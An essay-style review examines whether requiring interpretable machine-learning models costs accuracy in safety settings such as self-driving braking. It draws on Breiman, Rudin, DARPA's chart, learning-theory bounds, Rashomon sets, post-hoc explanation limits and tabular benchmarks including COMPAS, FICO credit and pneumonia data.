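# The Trade-off Between Explainability and Accuracy in Machine-Learned Safety Systems

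## What is said to be traded, and how the claim arose

The trade-off between explainability and accuracy is the supposed rule that a machine-learned system performs worse when people must be able to understand its decisions. Engineers build such systems by fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The programs that do best on hard tasks often contain millions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can interpret as reasons for a decision. If the rule holds, it matters most where mistakes injure people. Self-driving cars are the clearest example, but doctors, lenders and courts face similar problems.

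Suppose a team is choosing between two driving systems. Over the same 10,000 simulated journeys, the first collides 10 times and the second 12 (the numbers are invented). Nobody on the team can explain why the first system acts as it does. With the second, an engineer can trace the steps that led to any collision and correct the faulty one. The two extra collisions don't establish that explainability makes a system less safe, though someone who assumes the trade-off exists would read them that way. The difference could be chance, the second system may improve faster because engineers can fix its faults, and simulated collisions don't directly measure injuries on real roads. It would make sense to check whether explainability reduces safety at all before debating whether to accept the reduction.

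### One braking decision

In September 2026, MIT News gave an example of the kind of failure that makes people want explanations. A car controlled by a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) brakes for no apparent reason and blocks the path of an oncoming emergency vehicle.

If the car's braking model is interpretable, a person can follow the model's own decision procedure to the answer. For example, the model might be a short list of rules, one of which is to brake if an object lies in the car's lane and the car would reach it within two seconds. An engineer can read down the list and find the rule that applied. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a spectrum of interpretability, from models in which a person can see how all the variables act together to models under some light constraint, such as that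 the output must rise whenever a certain input rises. A braking model that never brakes less hard as the gap ahead shrinks would meet such a constraint, and an engineer could rule out one kind of error without understanding the rest of the model. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, include the audience in their definition of explainability, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a passenger.

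A black-box model is one whose decision procedure people cannot follow. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, says this happens when the function is too complicated for any human to understand or when its owner keeps it secret. A deep network that turns camera images into brake pressure is a black box because it is too complicated. A two-line braking rule that the manufacturer refuses to disclose is a black box to a crash investigator, but not to the manufacturer.

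Engineers can add a post-hoc explanation to a black-box model, using a separate method to explain its decisions without changing the model itself. One common method, the saliency map, highlights the parts of the camera image that most influenced the output. Another trains a simpler model to imitate the original. Either might produce the message "braking for the vehicle ahead".

How far to trust the message depends on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what caused the decision. If the network had mistaken the emergency vehicle's flashing light for a red traffic signal, the message would be plausible but wrong about the cause. A saliency map might not expose the mistake, because it shows which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, although one shows the evidence for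 a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute.

A second model that imitates the first and agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and even a near-perfect imitator may use different inputs to reach the same outputs. Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. That seems right for explanations that imitate the whole model. The argument is weaker against an explanation of a single decision, which could correctly identify why a system braked on one occasion without explaining any other.

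Post-hoc explanation does not reduce test performance, because it leaves the model unchanged, but the explanation may not be faithful to how the model decides. The accuracy loss (the performance lost by requiring explainability, measured against the best system without that requirement) is therefore a question about interpretable models and about networks that designers rebuild to expose their reasons. One way to rebuild a network is to add a concept bottleneck, a layer that forces the network to decide from named human concepts.

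### What counts as accuracy

Most published comparisons use the model's test score. Developers hold back some examples during training, then count how often the model gets them wrong. For the braking model, these might be recorded moments on the road, each labeled with whether a careful driver would have braked. The score is easy to obtain and precise, but in its simplest form it weights all errors equally, so a needless stop on an empty street counts as much as a failure to stop for a child.

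Vehicle safety is measured differently from model accuracy, by collisions and injuries over distance driven. It depends on sensors, tyres, speed and the reactions of other road users as well as on the model. A car can be safer with a braking model that has a slightly worse test score if the model's errors are mostly harmless, or if its engineers have found and removed the dangerous ones.

When a human driver or remote operator can step in, safety depends on how many failures neither the vehicle nor the supervisor prevents. In the earlier comparison of two candidate systems, supervisors might prevent 2 of the first system's 10 collisions but 5 of the second's 12, because they can anticipate the second system's mistakes. The first system would then have 8 collisions and the second 7, reversing their ranking. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations help supervisors catch errors.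 Explanations could also make errors harder to catch, by making a bad decision sound reasonable.

### What exactly is the claim?

Someone who says that making a model explainable reduces its accuracy might mean that the loss is unavoidable, that it is common in practice, or that it is large enough to matter. People switch between these claims, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

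If interpretability always reduces accuracy, no interpretable model should match the best black box that competent people can build for the same task. A single well-checked tie is enough to refute this claim, and people who defend it in so strong a form are surprisingly hard to find. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) comes close when it states that explainability "will always generate a cost". But those costs include people's time and computing resources, and the paper claims only that explanations may degrade predictive performance.

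The claim that interpretable models are commonly less accurate than black boxes is about frequency, so a result on a single task can neither establish nor refute it. To refute it, researchers would need a broad set of tasks, chosen before anyone knew the results, on most of which interpretable models did as well as black boxes developed with the same effort. The tasks would also have to resemble the ones of interest, because equal accuracy on loan applications is weak evidence about camera images.

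Whether a loss of accuracy matters depends on the consequences of an error. One percentage point is trivial in a film recommender but may not be in emergency braking. A gap might be too small to matter because retraining the same model on slightly different data changes the score by as much, because engineers who understand the model can recover more accuracy than that by repairing the data, or because the additional errors injure nobody. Evidence of any of these would count against the claim, but a table of test scores alone rarely provides it.

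### Breiman's dilemma

The modern dispute goes back at least to *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001). Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming a simple model of how nature had produced the data. He wanted them to drop this habit and judge models by how well they predicted.

Breiman's evidence on the trade-off came from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. When he showed a large tree of the causes of court delay to a group of Colorado judges, they could read it well enough that one remarked on how slow a particular district was. A random forest combines the votes of 50 or 100 trees, each built with some randomness. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability,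 because nobody can trace a verdict through a hundred trees. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, and wrote that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

The grades don't show how much the forest's advantage over the single tree varied between data sets. In recognising printed letters, the forest erred on 3.4% of test cases and the single tree on 12.4%. In a diabetes data set, the error rates were 24.2% for the forest and 25.3% for the tree. A reader could have concluded from the same table that choosing the interpretable model sacrifices a lot of accuracy or very little.

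Breiman thought people could have both accuracy and understanding if they aimed for predictive accuracy first and then tried to understand why the model works. In his example, which used records of 155 hepatitis patients, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, turned into a probability) had an error rate of 17.4% and a forest 12.3%. He then scrambled the values of each variable in turn and measured how much worse the forest became, a method that would now be called post-hoc explanation. He found two variables that each carried nearly all the predictive information, and they were different from the two that had appeared most important in the regression.

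Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at the firm Fair Isaac, disagreed from experience in a published comment on the paper. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, retells his objection. However much complexity he added, he could not beat an interpretable scorecard, which also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception, but one exception is enough to refute the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable. The two men still disagreed about how common the trade-off is, and neither had the broad tally of tasks needed to settle the question.

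### The DARPA chart

Fifteen years later, in August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, opened a programme on explainable AI. In its funding call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It said that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate. The next day the programme's manager presented slides to prospective applicants, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), which illustrated the trade-off with a chart. It plotted over a dozen families of technique by prediction accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end.

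The chart was not based on data. Neither axis has a scale, and Gunning marked it "notional". The absence of data was Rudin's main complaint in 2018. She attributed the chart to the funding call, although the captioned figures there show other things and the chart appears in Gunning's slides. She also pointed out that a real version would require someone to decide how to measure explainability and which algorithms to run. It would hardly be fair, she argued, to compare a tree-growing method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She added that one can always create a trade-off by removing parts from a complex model until it gets worse.

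These are good reasons not to treat the chart as evidence, but they don't show that the tension is unreal. DARPA used the chart to advertise a problem it wanted researchers to solve. Gunning's next slides propose deep networks that learn more explainable features, better interpretable models, and methods that infer an explainable model from any black box. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha describe the measurements the agency planned, in trials where people would work with a system with and without its explanations, and also with a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. They write, slightly more cautiously than before, that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. Turek was still showing the chart on DARPA's behalf in 2021, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, and still marking it notional.

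### Rudin's denial and the survey authors' reply

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off, which is a narrower claim than her slogan that the trade-off is a myth. For structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past offences, she reports that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well after proper data preparation. She allows that some application might need a complete black box, but she had not yet found one in her own work, which covered healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance but not driving.

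Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy. Her team spent years predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some about cables from the 1890s. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team could read a model, notice a problem, and correct the data. This is only one project, reported by the team that did the work. Still, it points to a weakness in nearly every comparison of test scores, which holds the data fixed and so misses the gains an engineer could make by understanding the model and correcting the data.

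By 2025 Rudin had specified more precisely that her denial of the trade-off applies to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two people with identical records may leave prison and only one may be arrested again. Such data tend to allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy (a Rashomon set), some of which are likely to be simple. She treats computer vision and language, where very complex networks dominate, as problems without noise, since an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. Breiman's table fits this distinction fairly well, with a wide accuracy gap on letters and a narrow one on diabetes. His hepatitis figures fit less well, though Rudin would answer that plain logistic regression is too weak to represent what interpretable models can do.

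Driving appears to involve questions on both sides of her line, since there is a definite answer to whether a cyclist is in the camera image but not to whether the cyclist is about to swerve.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between performance and transparency, but add that understanding a system better can lead people to correct its deficiencies. They reply to Rudin that flexible models do perform better under certain conditions, which a later survey, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), restates. The function to be learned must be complex, the data must spread widely over the values each variable can take, and there must be enough data to support a complex model. Rudin's claim about well-structured tables is compatible with these conditions, so the two sides differ more in tone than in substance. Even so, *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and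 Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) still describes the existence of the trade-off as widely debated and cites work on both sides.

Driving surely meets the condition on complexity, and a company with a large fleet may well meet the one on quantity. The condition on spread is harder to meet. Emergency vehicles rarely cross a car's path, so even a huge set of driving recordings may contain few examples of the situation the car mishandled in the braking example.

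## What theory says about the cost of an interpretable model

The amount of data affects the trade-off in general, not only for rare events such as emergency vehicles. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, use standard learning theory to explain why. They assume only that someone can judge whether each model a team might end up with is interpretable enough for the task and the audience, and they leave interpretability itself undefined. The acceptable models form a smaller class within the class of all models the team might end up with. Requiring interpretability makes the team choose from the smaller class. For a braking model, the large class might be every decision tree with up to a thousand splits, and the smaller class might be every tree with at most five.

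### Two sources of error

The error of the chosen model has two parts. Approximation error is the error that the best model in the class would still make, and more data cannot remove it. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using a limited sample, since the team may pick one that fits chance patterns in that sample.

Shrinking the class of models can't reduce approximation error, because the larger class contains every model in the smaller one, so its best model is at least as good. It usually reduces estimation error, though, because fewer candidates mean fewer chances for a bad model to look good by luck.

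Whether an interpretable model is less accurate depends on which of these changes is bigger. If the team has far more data than the large class needs, estimation error is close to zero in both classes, and the loss in accuracy is the difference between their best members, which may be nothing or a lot. With a moderate amount of data, the small class may reduce estimation error by more than it increases approximation error, which makes the interpretable model more accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur. Finding a trade-off on one problem therefore does not contradict finding none on another.

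For a class of |H| models and n training examples, a textbook bound on estimation error is roughly √(ln|H| / 2n), with constants dropped. Suppose, for illustration, that the interpretable class has 2^20 models (about a million), the large class has 2^2000, and the best interpretable model's error rate is five percentage points higher than that of the best model in the large class. The natural logarithms of the class sizes are about 13.9 and 1,386. The table gives the resulting bounds, in percentage points, on how far each team's model could fall short of the best model in the large class. The interpretable column includes the five-point difference.

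| Training examples | Interpretable class | Large class |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 26.3 |
| 100,000 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 225,000 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

The interpretable class has the better bound until about 225,000 examples, after which the large class does. This crossover depends heavily on how much worse the best interpretable model is. If it were only one point worse, the large class would need 25 times as many examples, about 5.6 million, to have the better bound. The crossover also depends on the constants in the bound. Dziugaite and colleagues limit estimation error to twice the largest gap between training error and true error, and including that factor of two would move the crossover to about 900,000.

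The crossover can also come much earlier if some model in the large class makes no errors, because the bound for that class then shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The interpretable class doesn't get this faster rate while its best model still errs 5% of the time. With the same invented numbers, the crossover would come at about 20,000 examples. This fits Rudin's distinction between noisy and non-noisy problems, since a large network can approach zero error only where the input determines the answer.

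A bound is a value that the error will very probably stay below, and the real error may be far lower. A network with a million 32-bit weights belongs to a class of 2^32,000,000 models, and by the same formula it would need about 4.4 billion examples before its estimation term fell to five points. Engineers get good test scores from networks of that size with a tiny fraction of the data, so the figure of 225,000 is unsuitable for planning a project. A more dependable conclusion is that the small class has the advantage when data are scarce but loses it when they are plentiful, if the large class's best member is better.

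A team with a black box can reduce estimation error by penalising large weights or stopping training early, neither of which makes the model readable. If the team does this well, the interpretable model's advantage on scarce data may disappear. A team that is free to use any model can also use the interpretable one, so the best system anyone could build from the same data without the interpretability requirement is always at least as accurate as the best one built with it.

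The analysis also assumes that engineers decide what counts as interpretable before they train a model. In practice, they often fit several models, look at them, and keep one that makes sense. Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

### The price of interpretability

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) treats interpretability as a matter of degree rather than sorting models into acceptable and unacceptable, since a tree with five splits is easier to read than one with fifty. In this framework, people read a model in steps, such as one coefficient of a weighted sum or one split of a tree at a time. A model is more interpretable if it takes fewer steps to read, or if the partial models along the way already predict well, and the user decides how much each of these counts. Finding the most accurate model at each level of interpretability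 gives a curve, and the price of interpretability is the accuracy lost in moving along it toward more interpretable models.

Their main example uses test scores from Californian schools. The first model predicts a school's average score from the percentage of students who qualify for a subsidised lunch, and has a mean squared error of 0.122. Adding the district's average income changes nothing at first. Reducing the weight on the lunch variable to allow for income lowers the error to 0.117. Adding the percentage of students still learning English lowers it to 0.099, and adding spending per student to 0.097. The best weighted sum of all ten variables has an error of 0.095, so the four readable steps achieve over nine-tenths of the possible improvement.

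That loss of accuracy is small, but it is measured against a modest baseline. A random forest or a neural network might be more accurate than any weighted sum of these variables, in which case interpretability would reduce accuracy by more than the curve indicates.

How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up also depends on what people find easy to read. Bertsimas and colleagues give a toy problem in which a model estimates a child's age from height and weight, which are strongly correlated. The best equation gives height a large positive coefficient and weight a negative one, and its error is 0.25. However, someone who has read only the height term has a model with an error of 1.13. Making the first step as accurate as possible on its own reduces the error after that step to 0.42, but raises the error of the finished two-step model to 0.39. Both finished equations have two coefficients,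 so a person who measured interpretability by counting coefficients would rate them the same. If a regulator demanded "an interpretable model" without specifying the kind, the resulting loss of accuracy would be undetermined.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

A team can compute the price only by searching for good interpretable models, and the search may be expensive. It would help to know in advance whether there is anything to find. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, try to establish when there must be, by way of the Rashomon set, which they define as every model in the class whose training error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. Their argument has three premises:

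- Size: the Rashomon set of the complex class is large, in the sense that it contains many good models that behave differently from one another, with room around each.
- Closeness: for every good complex model, some model in the simple class behaves almost the same way.
- Smoothness: models that behave almost the same way have almost the same error.

These premises imply that the Rashomon set contains several simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains this geometrically by packing the set with non-overlapping balls, each centred on a good complex model. By the closeness premise, every ball contains at least one simple model, so a set with room for more balls contains more simple models. Without closeness, the simple models might all lie far from the good ones. Smoothness is needed because a simple model right beside a good one could otherwise make many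 more errors.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr construct an artificial case that shows how much the size premise matters, in which the simple class is a random sample of 100,000 complex models. If 1% of the complex models are good, a simple class of 526 is enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models. Real interpretable models are not a random sample of a complex class, so these figures illustrate the role of size but can't be used to predict results for rule lists.

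The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the closeness premise, which nearly assumes the conclusion. If every good complex model has a close approximation in the simple class, then so does the best one, and a good simple model exists even if the Rashomon set is small. A large set helps mainly when the approximations are rough, because it leaves enough room around some good model for a rough approximation to be good too. Mathematicians have proved closeness for certain pairs of classes, such as smooth curves and step functions with enough steps. Semenova and colleagues concede that the conditions are hard to verify for most methods and data sets in actual use.

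They instead suggest comparing how quite different algorithms score on a data set, as an indirect sign. If the scores are about the same, the Rashomon set may well be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. On all 52 public data sets they tried, training error fell at first and then levelled off as they allowed trees or polynomials to become more complex, while the share of good models in the class shrank. This is decent evidence that extra complexity often stops being useful, at least within those two families of model.

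These theorems also don't guarantee that a simple model is interpretable. Here, a class of models is simple if it is small or has limited ability to fit arbitrary data. A class of three enormous neural networks is simple in this sense, but nobody could read any of them. To get an interpretable model, the team has to pick a simple class whose members people can follow, and the closeness premise has to hold for that class.

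### Noise and the size of the Rashomon set

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes large Rashomon sets to randomness in the outcomes. Suppose that one model is wrong on 5% of cases and another on 10%, and that chance then reverses a fifth of the recorded outcomes. The models' measured error rates become 23% and 26%. The gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to three, so more models fall within any fixed tolerance of the best.

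Semenova, Chen and colleagues emphasise a different effect, which works through the analyst's choices. Noise makes it harder to predict whether a model will be right on a given case. For the better model in the example, the error variance rises from about 0.05 to about 0.18. A score on a limited sample becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases, and the gap between training error and test error widens. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice the gap and move to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger fraction of the models in that class are close to the best, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will be accurate enough.

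They support several of these steps separately. They prove that random label flips raise the variance. On four real data sets, they show that cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data for checking) selects shallower trees as they add noise. They also show on 19 data sets that simpler classes have a higher proportion of good models, and prove it for decision trees under some assumptions. The whole path still depends on the analyst reacting sensibly, and they note that many practitioners instead fit complicated black boxes to noisy data and add explanations afterwards.

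The three-point gap in the example is real if the noise comes from outcomes that can't be predicted from the records. But if the noise comes from a clerk mistyping a fifth of the outcomes, the models' true accuracies differ by five points, and the test measures only three points of that gap. A safety engineer should therefore find out why the labels are noisy before accepting that two models are equally good.

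### Does the argument carry over to cameras?

Rudin herself said in 2025 that the Rashomon effect may be weaker on non-noisy problems, in which she includes computer vision. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, is more optimistic and argues that deep vision networks do have Rashomon sets, because some networks built to reason by comparison with past cases were as accurate as the unconstrained originals. The two positions are compatible, since a Rashomon set can contain an interpretable network even if the set is too small for anyone to have predicted this from theory.

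The size premise may still hold for camera images, since differently trained networks often end up with similar scores. Closeness is the bigger problem, because a cyclist can appear anywhere in the frame, in any light, and a rule list that checks five pixels can't come close to imitating a good cyclist detector. Rudin accepted in 2018 that sparsity makes no sense at the level of pixels. She proposed that designers of vision systems define interpretability differently, for instance by making a network compare parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. Closeness might hold for such networks, but the evidence has to come from building and testing them, and some networks with named concepts leak other information through those concepts. Smoothness also needs care, because if a braking decision counts simply as right or wrong, a tiny change in the model's output near the threshold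 can turn a right decision into a wrong one.

The argument looks stronger for the later stages of a driving system. These stages work from a list of objects with positions and speeds, which an earlier component has extracted from the image. Their inputs are therefore meaningful quantities, and what other road users will do next is uncertain. Rudin expects simple models to match complex ones in accuracy under roughly these conditions. An interpretable planner would still be working with any mistakes the earlier component made in the list.

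Average error can also hide failures in the rare cases that matter most for safety. Suppose an emergency vehicle appears in one of every 10,000 test moments. A model that mishandles every one of them loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, so it can still belong to a Rashomon set with a tolerance of one point. Two models in the set can have the same overall accuracy but block ambulances at very different rates. Either the interpretable model or the black box could be the dangerous one, but an engineer is more likely to spot the fault in a model that people can read.

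### Models that exist but are hard to find

Even when an accurate interpretable model exists, a computer may not be able to find it in a reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with rules that have three alternative conditions, each a list of facts that must all be true. For example, a braking rule might apply if an object is in the lane and getting closer, or if the light is red and the stop line is near, or if a pedestrian is at the kerb and facing the road. When some rule of this form fits the training data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably find one that does so in a practical amount of time as the number of possible facts grows, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

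The difficulty disappears if the learner may write its answer in a different form. Any rule with three alternatives is logically equivalent to a long list of checks that must all pass, where each check passes if at least one of three facts is true. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 64,000 possible checks. A computer can start with all of them and delete each one that fails on a training example where braking was correct. The remaining list predicts well but may be far too long to read. This method also requires more data, since the number of examples needed for the standard guarantee grows with the cube of the number of facts instead of in direct proportion to it.

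The short rule is perfectly accurate, but the algorithm didn't find it. A team that saw the unreadable list succeed and the search for a short rule fail might wrongly conclude that short rules are inaccurate. Rudin thinks Breiman made a similar mistake when he gave decision trees a B for prediction. He was grading CART, his own 1984 method, which chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the whole tree. She reports that current algorithms can find accurate trees with few splits in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets.

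Rudin's point about CART is fair, and it shows that worst-case hardness doesn't rule out success on ordinary problems. But her evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, including credit and bail records. In 2018, she acknowledged that interpretable models can take considerable computing time and expertise to build, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. Such an organisation may lose substantial accuracy in practice even if the theoretical loss is zero.

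### Explaining a black box instead

A team can avoid all these difficulties by keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation. This does not reduce accuracy, but doubts remain about whether the explanations are reliable, as Fazelpour notes in *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024).

The trade-off can return if a regulator responds to those doubts by accepting only faithful explanations, and measures faithfulness by how often a simple imitator gives the same answer as the black box. This requirement rules out every black box that no simple model can imitate well, so it constrains learning. Dziugaite and colleagues give the models that can be imitated well as one example of an interpretable class.

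There is also a limit on how much accuracy such a black box can add. If the imitator agrees with the black box on 99% of cases, the team could use the imitator instead and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, because the two models are both right or both wrong wherever they agree.

With 90% agreement, the black box can be more accurate than the imitator by a wider margin. Suppose the two models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. If the black box is right on 700 of those and the imitator on 300, the black box is four percentage points more accurate overall. All of that advantage comes from the 1,000 decisions that the imitator, as an explanation of the black box, gets wrong.

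Two models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, an imitator could predict the scores well from a variable that COMPAS doesn't use.

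Methods that assign credit to individual inputs face a more general difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are both complete and linear, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output on a given case and its output on some baseline. It is linear if the credits for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate credits. The paper proves that when the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions about how the model behaves near a given case.

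A braking model with one input, the gap to the car ahead, shows how this can happen. If the model applies no brakes at the baseline gap of 50 metres and 60% of full pressure at 10 metres, then by completeness the gap must receive a credit of 60, whatever the model does at other distances. One such model might brake harder as the gap shrinks from 10 metres to 9, while another eases off. Both have the same explanation, although the second is dangerous.

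These theorems establish how post-hoc methods can fail. A particular method may still work well on a particular network, but the user needs some way to tell whether it has. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to learn whether the car brakes harder at 9 metres than at 10, an engineer can run the model at both distances.

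Other defenders favour counterfactual explanations, which give a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Anyone with access to the model can check such an explanation by making the change. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that knowing it doesn't help a decision-maker consider facts outside the database. Her objections have less force in a crash investigation, where the question may be whether a flashing light caused the car to brake. An investigator could remove the light from the recording and run the model again. If the car no longer brakes, the light made a difference on that occasion, but the investigator still wouldn't know how the car responds to flashing lights in other scenes.

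## Comparisons on tabular data: bail, credit, medicine and public policy

In theory, using an interpretable model could reduce accuracy by almost any amount, or not at all, so researchers have to measure the loss. Most of their measurements use tables, in which each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a fact about the case, such as income. Interpretable models are most likely to match the accuracy of less interpretable ones on this kind of data, because people already understand the columns and the outcomes are often noisy.

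### What makes a comparison fair

In a fair comparison, researchers train both models on the same rows, spend equal effort tuning them (choosing settings such as the number of splits in a tree), and score them on rows used for neither step. Many use nested cross-validation. They divide the rows into, say, ten parts, tune and train each model on nine of them, and score it on the tenth. To compare settings, they split the nine parts again. They repeat the whole process until every part has served as the test. If they chose settings by test score instead, they would give an unfair advantage to whichever model had more settings to adjust, usually the black box.

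A difference in scores also has to be large enough to rule out luck. Suppose one model gets 736 of 1,000 held-out cases right and another gets 730. The lead comes entirely from the cases on which they disagree. If they disagree on 80, the first model is right on 43 and the second on 37. Eighty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than half the time, so this result is not a good reason to prefer the first model.

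Rudin objects to comparing a tree method from 1984 with a modern neural network, and a study she co-authored shows why. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compares many methods on one set of loan records. CART, the 1984 method, got 70.2% of cases right using the original columns. A neural network got 73.1% after the team had divided each column into ranges, such as an average account age of 48 months or less. CART got 71.2% with the same prepared columns, and logistic regression, which is also interpretable, matched the network at 73.1%. Comparing only the first two figures would make interpretability appear to reduce accuracy by about three percentage points.

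Using one weak method to represent all interpretable models can also create an accuracy gap. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year. A decision tree classified about 82% of the students correctly. XGBoost, a popular black box that adds together many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, classified about 89% correctly. Logistic regression, which is also interpretable, reached about 88%, reducing the gap from seven points to one.

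Modern interpretable models can get the same unequal treatment. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) adds up one plotted curve for each column and, optionally, a heat map for some pairs of columns. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) compares EBM with other models on 55 data sets, but leaves out the pairs to save computing time. The paper acknowledges that this may understate EBM's performance.

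### Re-arrest, credit and pneumonia

The best-known example of a simple model matching a more complex one involves COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting re-arrest. Rudin's 2018 paper gives a complete alternative model, which the CORELS algorithm learned from Florida records. This model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. COMPAS can use more than 130 factors, yet both models are right only about two-thirds of the time. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* also reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than a simple model based on age and criminal history.

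This is strong evidence that courts gain no accuracy from COMPAS's complexity. It is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because COMPAS is one company's product and may not be the best black box that someone could build from the same records. A much better one seems unlikely, though, because people with the same record so often behave differently afterward.

The credit example came from Fair Isaac (FICO), the firm where Hoadley had designed scorecards. In 2018 FICO ran a public contest in explainable machine learning, using records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit. Entrants had to use 23 columns of data to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments at some point in two years. About half of the borrowers in the data had fallen that far behind.

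Chen and colleagues won the contest's FICO Recognition Award with a two-layer additive model. They grouped the columns into ten subscales, such as the length of a person's credit history. Within each subscale, the model adds up points and converts the total into a probability of default. It then combines the ten probabilities in a weighted sum. They also constrained the model so that, for example, a longer credit history could never raise a person's estimated risk.

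The interpretable model was right on 73.8% of held-out cases, and the best black box, XGBoost, on 73.2%. Both models' scores varied by about two points from one test part to another, so the result is best read as a tie. XGBoost also benefited from the prepared columns, scoring only 70.9% with the original ones. Comparing that figure with 73.8% would have exaggerated the case for interpretability.

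Interpretable models in the contest can also differ greatly from one another. Rudin reports an additive model with only 21 yes-or-no terms that got about 72.3% accuracy and took under four seconds to build. A set of logical rules by another team got 71.1%, but its AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, was only 0.621, against 0.806 for the two-layer model. Lenders generally want to rank applicants, so the rules would serve them badly even though their accuracy was fairly close to the additive model's.

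In medicine, the standard example is a study of pneumonia patients that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. They wanted to predict which patients would die so that a hospital could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Their additive model, an early relative of EBM, predicted deaths about as well as the black-box models they tried. When they read its terms, they found that asthma lowered a patient's estimated risk of dying from pneumonia.

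The pattern in the data was real because doctors had tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital using the model to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people who most needed care. Because the model was a sum of separate terms, the team could find the asthma term and correct it without changing the others.

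A held-out test would not have exposed this fault, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. Correcting the term might lower the test score while making the model safer. Driving data could produce a similar fault. If people slow down near schools and so have few collisions there, a model trained on their records could learn that driving fast near schools is low-risk.

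### How often do interpretable models tie?

Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and researchers at the business school INSEAD examined nearly 100 benchmark data sets, covering pricing, medical diagnosis, bankruptcy and purchasing, among other things. On almost 70% of them, an interpretable model could replace the black box with no loss of accuracy, according to INSEAD Knowledge. This broader count gives an indication of how common such ties are, which a few famous examples can't establish.

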